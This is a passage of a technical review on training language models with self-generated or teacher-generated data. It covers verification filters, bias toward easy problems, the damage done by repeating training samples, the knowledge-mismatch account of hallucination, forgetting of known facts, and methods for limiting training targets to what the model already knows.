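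Voting does unusually badly when there are only two possible answers. If the model is right 40% of the time and six wrong answers share the remaining 60% equally, the right answer wins a five-vote poll about 60% of the time, with ties broken at random. Voting therefore works best when errors are spread across many answers, and fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours queries on which the model's surviving responses agree, but agreement can also mean that the model has little left to learn from a question. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), in which the model also writes the questions, uses agreement to discard those it already solves. To catch badly posed questions, it first has the model solve each question again in a fresh context and keeps only those where the model reaches its original answer.

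### A model that judges its own answers

Self-Verified Distillation, the method that Lee and Liang published in May 2026, uses the model itself as the verifier. They collected about 53,000 mathematics, 26,000 science and 9,000 coding questions and threw away the supplied answers. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions and then judged each of them in three stages:

- It guessed the question from the solution alone, then compared its guess with the real question.
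- It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
- It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

Each stage ran five times, and a solution had to pass every time. For each question, Lee and Liang trained on the first solution that passed. The scores below are percentages for Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Before training | Unfiltered solutions | Accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
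| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

Training on accepted solutions raised the average by 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. The paper's abstract gives larger gains, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, because it adds the gains from two tests. With a simpler check, which only asked the model whether the answer was correct, the gain in mathematics was 4.9 points for the same number of solutions and repeated judgements. Training on every accepted solution instead of one per question also reduced the gain to 4.9 points.

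The mathematics figures may overstate the benefit of checking. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the score on it was 61.0% with three judgements per stage but 69.3% with five. On the four mathematics tests that Lee and Liang used to choose settings, training on accepted solutions raised scores by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 3.8 for unfiltered ones. The ranking of the two checks is based on the same two small contests, so the comparison needs repeating.

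Lee and Liang also applied the same checks to the untrained model at test time, using up to 168 model calls per problem. With the checks, it scored 68.0% on AIME and 45.3% on HMMT, close to the trained model's scores with one call. Training therefore seems to have given the model most of the benefit that the checks could provide in mathematics.

### Why did unchecked coding answers help one team and hurt another?

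Training on unchecked answers improved coding in Apple's experiment but lowered all three of Lee and Liang's coding scores, by between 1.1 and 2.1 points. Both teams trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters and tested them on LiveCodeBench, so neither model size nor subject matter can explain the difference. However, Apple used the Instruct and Thinking versions.

The sampling settings are the most likely cause, since Lee and Liang used a lower temperature and looser truncation than Apple did for its Qwen models. A low temperature makes the model favor its first choice more strongly, which helps if that choice is usually right. This may be more often the case for the mathematics and science questions, where the unfiltered solutions did help.

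The length of training also differed. Lee and Liang trained for 4,000 steps of 64 examples, or 28 passes over the coding questions if each supplied one solution. They kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, so that model may have had fewer passes. Apple trained its Thinking models for 300 steps. Many passes over wrong programs could do harm that a short run would not. Running both recipes on the same model and prompts would separate these causes, but nobody has done so yet.

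*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own outputs after filtering them. In early experiments on code, before Meta added a check, training this model on its own data was "not helpful (and can even degrade performance)". People often cite the report as evidence that a model can't learn from its own outputs, but it gives no scores for those experiments and describes what Meta did next. The model wrote unit tests for its solutions, a program ran them along with other automatic checks, and the model revised whatever failed. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check, and generated about a million this way.

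### Easy problems fill the kept set

A problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies eighteen times as many accepted responses as one it solves 5% of the time. In Chaudhry's mixed set, the 34 hard prompts out of 100 supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted responses, and five prompts supplied none.

Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most ten solutions per problem. A cap like this changes what the training optimises. Dividing the earlier equation by *a* gives

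$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\mid r(y)=1\right] = \frac{\nabla a}{a} = \nabla\log a$$

Training on the same number of accepted responses from every problem follows the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate, which gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. Training on every accepted response follows the gradient of the success rate itself. Neither method helps with a problem that has no accepted responses. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that none of eight samples will be accepted.

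Tightening the check can make this worse. Meta at first had earlier Llama 3 versions grade the code in its rejection-sampled data for correctness and style, and kept only responses with perfect scores. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed too many hard prompts. They recovered after Meta revised responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. However, dropping easy prompts may not help. Chaudhry kept only prompts that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set, though re-running the same evaluation on another machine could change accuracy by about as much.

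### When checking provably helps

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied the same trade-off in linear regression, where they could derive the size of the error. A model fitted to *n* real data points predicts answers to new questions and adds random noise with standard deviation σ. A verifier accepts any answer within δ of the truth, and the model is refitted to the accepted answers.

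Suppose the true answer is 12 and the model predicts 10. Without a verifier, the generated answers scatter around 10, so refitting gives 10 again on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and the verifier accepts answers within δ = 1 of the truth, about 17% of the answers pass, and they average 11.96. Refitting on these answers moves the prediction almost all the way to the truth, even though the verifier only accepts or rejects answers. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 2% pass. The kept set then consists mostly of answers to questions that the model already predicted well, which is the easy-problem effect again.

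When the noise is at least as large as the model's typical error and δ is smaller than the noise, Sheen and Zhou's bound on the remaining error simplifies to the order of

$$\frac{d}{n}\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)^4 + \frac{d\,\delta\,\sigma}{m}$$

for a model with *d* coefficients and *m* generated answers. The left term is what survives of the original error, and the right term comes from having a limited number of accepted answers. Halving δ divides the left term by 16 and the right term by 2, provided enough answers still pass. More noise shrinks the left term but increases the right one, so an intermediate amount works best. Sheen and Zhou compare this noise to sampling temperature.

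A tighter check can do harm if training updates only some of the coefficients. Errors in the frozen coefficients act as extra noise, and a tighter check accepts fewer answers, which leaves less data to average that noise out. As δ shrinks and the check tightens, the error first falls and then rises.

The verifier in this analysis has access to the truth, unlike a model judging itself. If the accepted range were centred on the model's own prediction of 10, the accepted answers would average 10 and refitting would change nothing. A self-judge therefore helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the generator. One way to encourage different mistakes is to work backwards from the solution to the question, as Lee and Liang's first stage does.

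### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives an example of a solution that reaches the correct answer, 45, although one of its steps states that 9 × 5 = 50. A check against the answer key accepts this solution, and the model then trains on the false step. The paper's method recalculates every step and rejects the solution.

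A random guess is more likely to pass an answer check when there are fewer possible answers. Suppose a model reasons correctly 40% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. With five options, 52% of its answers are correct, and 23% of those correct answers are guesses. With two options, 43% of the correct answers are guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guesses almost never pass.

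Attempts to get more accepted responses can let in more bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 produced more right answers with wrong reasoning and led to worse models. Singh and colleagues tried STaR's hints and got many more solutions of this kind, so they left the hints out.

A set of only correct responses also contains no failed attempts from which a model could learn when it is likely to be wrong. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

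### Repeating the accepted responses

Few responses to hard problems pass the check, so developers often train on a small accepted set many times. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested whether this does lasting damage. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct mathematics solutions using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. All three versions in the table received the same number of updates and were then trained once through on ordinary instructions unrelated to mathematics.

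| Training data | Accuracy after mathematics training | After the instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, each seen about 8 times | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| 4,480 solutions, each seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| The same 579 problems, a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% |

All three versions trained only on correct solutions, so filtering for correctness does not explain why only the one that saw the same texts more than once lost accuracy. On a separate arithmetic task, repeating correct samples and repeating unfiltered ones caused almost equal losses, 69.8 and 69.5 points in a harsher follow-up test.

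Repetition also over-sharpened the model, making it even more certain of tokens it already preferred. This doesn't fully explain the damage, because another version that Sheikh trained only once, on solutions sampled at temperature 0.5, stayed robust in the harsher tests even though its probabilities shifted about three-quarters as far. The loss from repetition varied almost fivefold between sets of training problems, so it is well established that repetition hurts, but not how much.

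Five updates of further reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost reasoning. Merging the trained matrices into the original weights and starting new matrices prevented the loss in ordinary follow-up training, but not in a harsher test. Using a new correct solution each time a problem came up in training prevented the loss in every test that kept training the original matrices. This required up to eight correct solutions per problem, which are hardest to collect for problems the model rarely solves.

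## Why can correct answers from a more knowledgeable model cause hallucination?

When a larger model writes the fine-tuning targets, some of them state facts that the smaller model never learned in pre-training. According to the knowledge mismatch hypothesis, these targets teach the smaller model to guess, even if they are all true. Checking the targets against an answer key doesn't detect this problem, because the smaller model may not know the facts in a correct target. The hypothesis also implies that training a model to answer "I don't know" when it does know the fact teaches it to withhold what it knows.

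Experiments support the part about guessing. They also show a different kind of damage, in which a model that learns new facts loses similar ones it already had.

### How a true answer can teach guessing

Suppose a model has never learned where horse races took place. When asked about any race, it gives a probability of 0.6 to "I don't know" and 0.04 to each of ten racecourses. A larger model then supplies ten training questions, each with a different racecourse as its correct answer.

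The average push on each response is its share of the targets minus its current probability, as it was for unchecked samples. Each racecourse is the target for a tenth of the questions, so it gets a push of 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06. "I don't know" is never the target, so it gets a push of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. If the model can't tell the questions apart, training settles when the model names each racecourse a tenth of the time and never abstains, which makes nine in ten of its answers wrong.

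The model can lower the loss further by memorising the ten answers. Memorising them takes longer and doesn't help with an eleventh question, which the model will still answer by naming a racecourse.

In the same way, a model learns to withhold answers it knows. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the target is "I don't know", training gives the right answer a push of −0.9. After enough targets like this, the model also abstains on other questions it could have answered.

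### Where the idea came from

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described the problem for models that imitate people. Suppose the person who wrote a response *x* had some information *h* that the model lacks. The model can only learn an average over the possibilities:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this average amounts to picking a value of *h* at random, with the probability the model assigns to it, and then writing as confidently as someone who had seen it. Gao also described the reverse case, where a model that knows more than the person gathers information it doesn't need. The mismatch can also involve skills. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates will use a calculator too rarely.

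John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, extended the idea to generated data in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a pre-trained model to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from the graph. If the fine-tuning data include the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo but the graph does not, the model learns to answer without knowing the answer. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, such as Alpaca, would learn to hallucinate more often. The imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues built that year scored lower on factual questions, but their experiment didn't isolate the cause.

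### Training a small model on a larger model's knowledge

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested the prediction with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta. Each version answered the training questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with lists of accepted answers. If a response contained an accepted answer, that answer became the target. Otherwise the target was "I don't know". Wee and Baghdadi then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on each set of targets and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

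Both sets contain only correct answers, apart from a few mistakes in the answer key. The sets differ in which model's knowledge determined whether each target was an answer or "I don't know". In the table, the number before each arrow comes from the small model's own targets, and the number after it comes from the larger model's.

| Passes over the data | Wrong answers | Correct answers | "I don't know" | Share of the extra answers that were wrong |
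|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 → 1,168 | 7,205 → 8,390 | 9,644 → 7,966 | 29% |
| 2 | 1,072 → 1,546 | 7,019 → 7,904 | 9,433 → 8,074 | 35% |
| 3 | 704 → 1,459 | 7,362 → 7,495 | 9,458 → 8,570 | 85% |
| 4 | 643 → 2,150 | 7,016 → 7,887 | 9,865 → 7,487 | 63% |
| 5 | 426 → 1,134 | 6,614 → 7,475 | 10,484 → 8,915 | 45% |

After five passes, training on the larger model's targets led the small model to attempt 1,569 more questions and give 708 more wrong answers. About 45% of the extra attempts were therefore wrong, compared with 6% of all the small model's attempts when it was trained on its own targets.

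The number of correct answers also rose, by 861. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, training on the larger model's targets scores higher unless a wrong answer loses more than about 1.2 points. The small model's own targets may have made it too cautious. A model can fail a question with one prompt and answer it with another, so some of the "I don't know" targets were probably for facts the small model knew.

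Wee and Baghdadi's experiment used only one pair of models, and the share of extra answers that were wrong varied between 29% and 85% from one pass to the next. The design also can't separate the effect of a mismatch in knowledge from the effect of having fewer "I don't know" targets. Every question that only the larger model could answer removed an "I don't know" from its set, so the small model may have learned to abstain less often, whatever the question. The answer key also filtered out the larger model's errors, which a student would learn from in ordinary generated data.

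### Unfamiliar questions get the answers of unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA that differed only in which questions had "I don't know" as the target. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the model before training and counting the wrong ones. One version was trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and on the correct answer for the rest. Another had the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned to questions at random.

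The first version abstained more as test questions became less familiar, while the version with randomly placed "I don't know" targets abstained at about the same rate regardless of familiarity. When every target was the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. So the placement of "I don't know" targets determines whether a model abstains on the right questions, though having fewer of these targets could still explain part of Wee and Baghdadi's result.

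Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a model develops a "blind guess" for questions it can't answer. This is the single distribution over responses that gives the lowest total loss on all the unfamiliar training examples:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, y_i)$$

For SFT, the loss on questions the model can't tell apart is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies of the targets, as in the racecourse example. To check this, Kang and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For familiar questions, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For unfamiliar ones, half the targets were B and half were C. A model that can't tell the unfamiliar questions apart has an average loss of 1.39 if it spreads its probability evenly over the four letters, but only 0.69 if it splits it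 evenly between B and C. On new questions, the trained model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. They found further support for the hypothesis in Mistral 7B.

The same thing happened with reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when doing so scored 0.

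A reward model can also learn to guess when it doesn't know whether an answer is correct. Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which every answer to an unfamiliar question was correct. The less familiar a question was, the more often the model rated answers to it as correct. A developer who filtered responses with such a model would keep many invented facts.

### Learning unknown facts damages known ones

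Guessing explains errors on questions that a model could never answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning also causes errors on questions the model could answer before. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions built from a database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?". They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They used the 170 answers to each question to sort the facts into four levels by how reliably the model answered correctly.

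The last column of the table shows how the model did on new questions after training only on unknown facts. The first figure was measured when its score on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes, and the second after 50 passes.

| Level | Most likely answers | Sampled answers | Share of the questions | Accuracy after training on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% | 95.6% → 55.8% |
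| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | 6.5% → 12.2% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | 0.6% → 3.2% |

With long training, the model lost 40 points on facts it had originally got right with every prompt. None of the targets in this experiment was "I don't know", so a drop in abstention can't explain the loss.

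In further runs, Gekhman and colleagues varied the proportion of unknown facts and kept the size of the training set fixed. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. By 50 passes it had learned everything, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the lower the accuracy on new questions. A straight-line formula accounts for 86% of the variation:

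$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. In a run with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training on only the best-known facts gave an accuracy of 40.5%, while training on maybe-known facts gave 43.6%, mostly because the model did better on other maybe-known facts.

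Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of question that never appeared in training. Training on unknown locations, for example, could lower accuracy on questions about who founded an organisation. The effect was weaker, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3 in the formula, but learning known facts also improved accuracy less on these questions. They took the lower accuracy on unrelated questions as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

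When the team replaced the targets for the unknown half with "I don't know", the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, and long training did not reduce its accuracy. But it answered only about 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43%. At least part of this drop came from the model abstaining on some questions it could otherwise have answered, as the hypothesis predicts.

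All of these tests use short answers. For longer text, Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on responses written either by a pre-trained model or by a version of it that could look up documents. Training on the responses written with documents made the model less factual, even though those responses drew on better information.

### New facts can overwrite similar old ones

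Kaplan and colleagues explain the loss of known facts as a form of forgetting. They use "hallucination" to mean only a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on highly known facts that were not in the training data.

Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes, as the model learned the question-and-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed near 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points lower when trained with the unknown facts than without them. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on maybe-known facts in the small model.

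To find out why, the team invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names such as "Bergadena", which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. After it had learned a million of them, its score on real places that it knew before had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 points with the random identifiers.

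Kaplan and colleagues then made intermediate versions by replacing one or two parts of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The table shows the results for 10,000 invented places. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal vectors for the invented places and for real cities, measured before training.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
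|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model has not simply run out of room, because a million random identifiers would then have pushed out old facts as well. Kaplan and colleagues propose that the new facts interfere with similar stored ones. In their simplified model of memory, each subject has a key vector *k* and each answer an output vector *u*. Learning that subject *j* has answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for a stored subject *h* by

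$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\big)\,\big(k_j \cdot k_h\big)$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The first bracket measures how far the update favours answer *y*, and the second how similar the two subjects are to the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because their keys point in similar directions. If enough of these changes add up, Greece overtakes Italy and the model gives the wrong country for Milan.

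This formula gets the order of the results right, but not their size. It implies that forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old fact. With the similarities in the table, that product is about 200,000 for a million random identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should so do more harm, but they cause a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. The cosine probably includes some component that all subjects share and that does no damage. Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide to the order.

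### Learning new facts while keeping the old ones

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is a form of self-distillation that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the format, then froze a copy. Next, they trained the model on all the facts with the loss given earlier, which adds to the SFT loss a KL penalty for drifting from the copy's predictions. They set the penalty's weight, λ, to 1 and compared the predictions at a temperature of 0.5. They also tried training only part of the network. In each layer, attention weights bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward weights then process each token separately.

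| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT with the penalty | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Plain SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

With the penalty, accuracy on known facts ended only about 2 points below its peak of 93%, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Methods that restrict the weights directly protected known facts much less, and the best of them, LoRA, reached 83.4%. In the experiment with 10,000 invented places, applying the penalty to only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as the full version, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The penalty therefore seems to preserve the copy's ranking of plausible answers.

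Training only the attention weights protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. The model still learned the format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known facts in the training set, so this method could suit a developer who wants to change only how a model responds. But in the two larger models, training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, so the team had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

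The team also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose responses came from an OpenAI model. This is close to the case Schulman described. Accuracy on known facts rose from 82.0% to 86.9% during plain SFT, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth pass. It ended at 85.2% with the penalty and 86.0% with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the untrained model's responses to the dataset's in 38.8% of cases. This rose to 50.5% after plain SFT, 52.3% with the penalty and 47.2% with attention-only training.

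This test has only 229 factual questions, so each score has a standard error of over 2 points. The final drop below the starting score is therefore weak evidence that ordinary instruction data does lasting harm. The gap of about 6 points between plain SFT and the two remedies is more convincing.

### Can both explanations hold?

The two explanations mostly concern different errors, and they account for different observations.

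| Observation | Learning to guess | Overwriting similar facts |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model's targets lead to fewer abstentions and more wrong answers | Explains it | Doesn't explain the fewer abstentions |
| Answers to unfamiliar questions copy the mix of unfamiliar targets | Explains it | Doesn't explain it |
| The model loses facts that it reliably knew | Only if guessing spreads to familiar questions | Explains it |
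| Harm reaches kinds of question absent from training | Explains it | Only if the subjects are similar |
| Name-like places do harm and random identifiers do little | Only if the model can tell the identifiers apart | Explains it |

Kaplan and colleagues treat the last observation as evidence against the guessing account, because the model trained on equally many unknown facts in both cases. But a model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a real city, so it could learn to guess about identifiers and answer everything else as before. A habit of guessing about invented places with realistic names, like Bergadena, could spread to real places like Milan. One could test this by training a separate model on each kind of invented place, then asking both models about real places they don't know, with "I don't know" allowed as an answer. If only the model trained on realistic names abstained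 less after training, the observation would no longer count against the guessing account.

Even so, guessing alone does not explain well why the model forgot well-known facts. The internal vectors for those facts drifted about twice as far when the model learned name-like places as when it learned identifiers, and the penalty removed both the extra drift and most of the forgetting. Wee and Baghdadi's result, by contrast, depends on how often a model abstains, which overwriting does not explain. A model could well have both problems. Keeping it close to an earlier copy would then protect what it knew, but would not teach it to abstain when it doesn't know. Teaching it to abstain requires different training targets. *Stick to What You Know*, a 2026 comparison of ways to fit training data to a model's knowledge, treats changing the targets as a separate approach.

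Another explanation combines parts of both. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models paid less attention to the key names in a question after learning new facts. Errors were more likely when a test question was worded like the training examples that contained those facts. A model that partly ignores the name will tend to give an answer that fits the type of question, which looks like a guess even if the model still stores the correct fact.

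Models sometimes hallucinate even when they still know the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Between 2.5% and 37% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and its settings, but the model often answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

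### Do soft targets help?

Training on a teacher's token probabilities (soft targets) preserves information about the teacher's uncertainty that is lost when training on its sampled responses (hard targets). If a teacher gives 1906 a probability of 0.55 and 1907 a probability of 0.45, a sampled response states one of the years as if it were certain.

In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) added soft targets from a larger model to ordinary SFT for three students and tested them on summarising news articles. They measured faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports the summary, not whether the model knows facts about the world. With the best weighting of the soft targets for each student, the average factual consistency score on XSUM, a set of BBC articles, rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama 2 7B, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 76.0% to 77.6%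 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Results were mixed on another measure, based on the model's attention to the article. For Llama 3.1 8B, this score fell from 80.7% to 78.0% on a different set of news articles, though scores varied by several points between runs.

When the teacher's probabilities are not available, sampling several responses per prompt can serve a similar purpose. In ten samples, the uncertain teacher would answer 1906 about five or six times and 1907 the other times. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that training on more responses per prompt brought students closer to the correct answers and reduced hallucination.

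Both methods depend on a teacher whose confidence matches its knowledge. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that teachers can become overconfident through reinforcement learning and pass this overconfidence on to their students, which then hallucinate most often on factual recall questions.

Soft targets also reflect the teacher's uncertainty rather than the student's. A teacher that has learned where the 1988 race took place might give the right racecourse a probability of 0.98. This is almost the same as a hard target, so it encourages guessing just as much in a student that has never learned the fact.

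## How can training answers be limited to what the model already knows?

A developer can stop fine-tuning from rewarding guesses by limiting the factual claims in the targets to ones the model already knows. A target is knowledge-aligned if the base model (the pre-trained model before fine-tuning) knows every factual claim in it, except those given in the prompt, which the model can copy. Such a target can still teach the model a format, a tone or how much detail to give. Writing a target can also require knowledge that the target doesn't state. For example, a model can write a haiku only if it knows how many syllables each line has, even though the haiku doesn't mention this.

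*Stick to What You Know*, from the company AppTek and RWTH Aachen University, compares four ways of producing these targets under the same training settings. Three reduced the share of false claims, but the simplest, training the model on its own answers, did not.

### What counts as knowing a fact?

A developer can't read a list of known facts out of a model's weights and can only judge from its answers, which depend on how the question is worded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storing a fact from knowing it. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia passage, and as known only if the model can answer four different questions about it, two of which ask in reverse. For instance, a model may be able to name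 the club where Oasis played their first gig but not the band that played its first gig at that club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they could not reason before answering.

A training answer may therefore contain a fact that the model stores but can't retrieve from the user's question. It isn't clear whether training on such answers does harm. Gekhman and colleagues got better results by training on facts the model sometimes got right than on facts it always got right, which suggests that a very strict filter would discard useful examples.

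### FLAME: the model writes its own targets

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the base model write the training answers for factual requests, on the assumption that it would mostly write what it knows. A model first separates requests that call for facts, such as one for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The non-factual requests keep their human-written answers. For each factual request, the base model reads five similar requests with human answers, which show it the format, and then writes ten answers to be used for training.

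The idea came from the finding that training on responses written with access to documents can make a model less factual. In a pilot test, 37.9% of the claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies were correct after it trained on its own biographies, compared with 35.7% after it trained on biographies written with documents. The gap was far larger in preference training, which raises the probability of one response relative to another. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the biographies written with documents over its own, the share of correct claims fell to 23.5%.

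However, the model's own answers can still contain guesses, and they may leave out facts that the model does know.

### UNIT-cut: deleting the claims the model finds unlikely

The other approach keeps the reference answer and removes the parts that the model doesn't know. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, do this with the base model's own probabilities, in a method called UNIT-cut. For each token in a claim, they look at the tokens that the base model considers most likely at that position. A second model judges whether each alternative would keep the meaning, contradict it or change the subject. The token's score is

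$$\frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}$$

Suppose the reference answer says that the fossil collector Mary Anning was born in 1799. At the position of the year, the base model gives "1799" a probability of 0.3, "1801" a probability of 0.2 and "Lyme", the start of her birthplace's name, a probability of 0.5. The formula ignores "Lyme" because it gives a place instead of a year, so the score of "1799" is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A claim's score is the product of its tokens' scores. UNIT-cut deletes the lowest-scoring quarter of all claims in the dataset, and a language model joins each answer's remaining claims into a fluent new answer. If an answer has no claims left, it is replaced with an apology.

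Wu and colleagues tested UNIT-cut on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, using eight mixtures of training data for each model. The share of correct claims in biographies rose in all 16 cases, by 3 to 21 points. Llama's answers became less informative in every case, according to a judge model told to ignore whether the claims were true. Qwen's became more informative in some cases and less in others.

The cutoff of one quarter is arbitrary. It deletes the same share of claims whether the base model knows nearly all of them or hardly any. The scores also work poorly for reasoning, because a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake can look certain.

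A variant, UNIT-ref, leaves the answer unchanged and adds a list of doubtful claims at the end. The trained models were poor at identifying false claims. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims listed and the share of true claims left off, was between 49% and 55% (guessing would give 50%). Even the best cutoff on the probability scores would have reached only 57% to 66%. The scores therefore predict poorly whether a claim is true, though they may better predict whether it appeared in the model's earlier training data.

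### Evidence Rewrite: checking the model's own answer

The Aachen team added two methods. One, Evidence Rewrite, starts with the base model's own answer to each factual prompt, as FLAME does. The base model then expands the answer to about twice its length, because later steps shorten it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the result into single claims and checks each against five Wikipedia passages. It then writes a new answer using only the supported claims, or a refusal if too few remain.

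This removes the model's false claims, but a lucky guess passes the check as easily as a fact the model knows.

### Recall Rewrite: questioning the model about each claim

Recall Rewrite starts with the reference answer and tests whether the base model can recall each factual claim in it. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims, sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions, and writes five questions about each remaining claim. The base model answers each question twice without seeing the claims or the reference answer. GPT-5 mini then labels each response as stating the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

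Let *e*ⱼ be the number of answers to question *j* that state the claim, and *d*ⱼ the number that contradict it. With the default thresholds, a claim counts as known if

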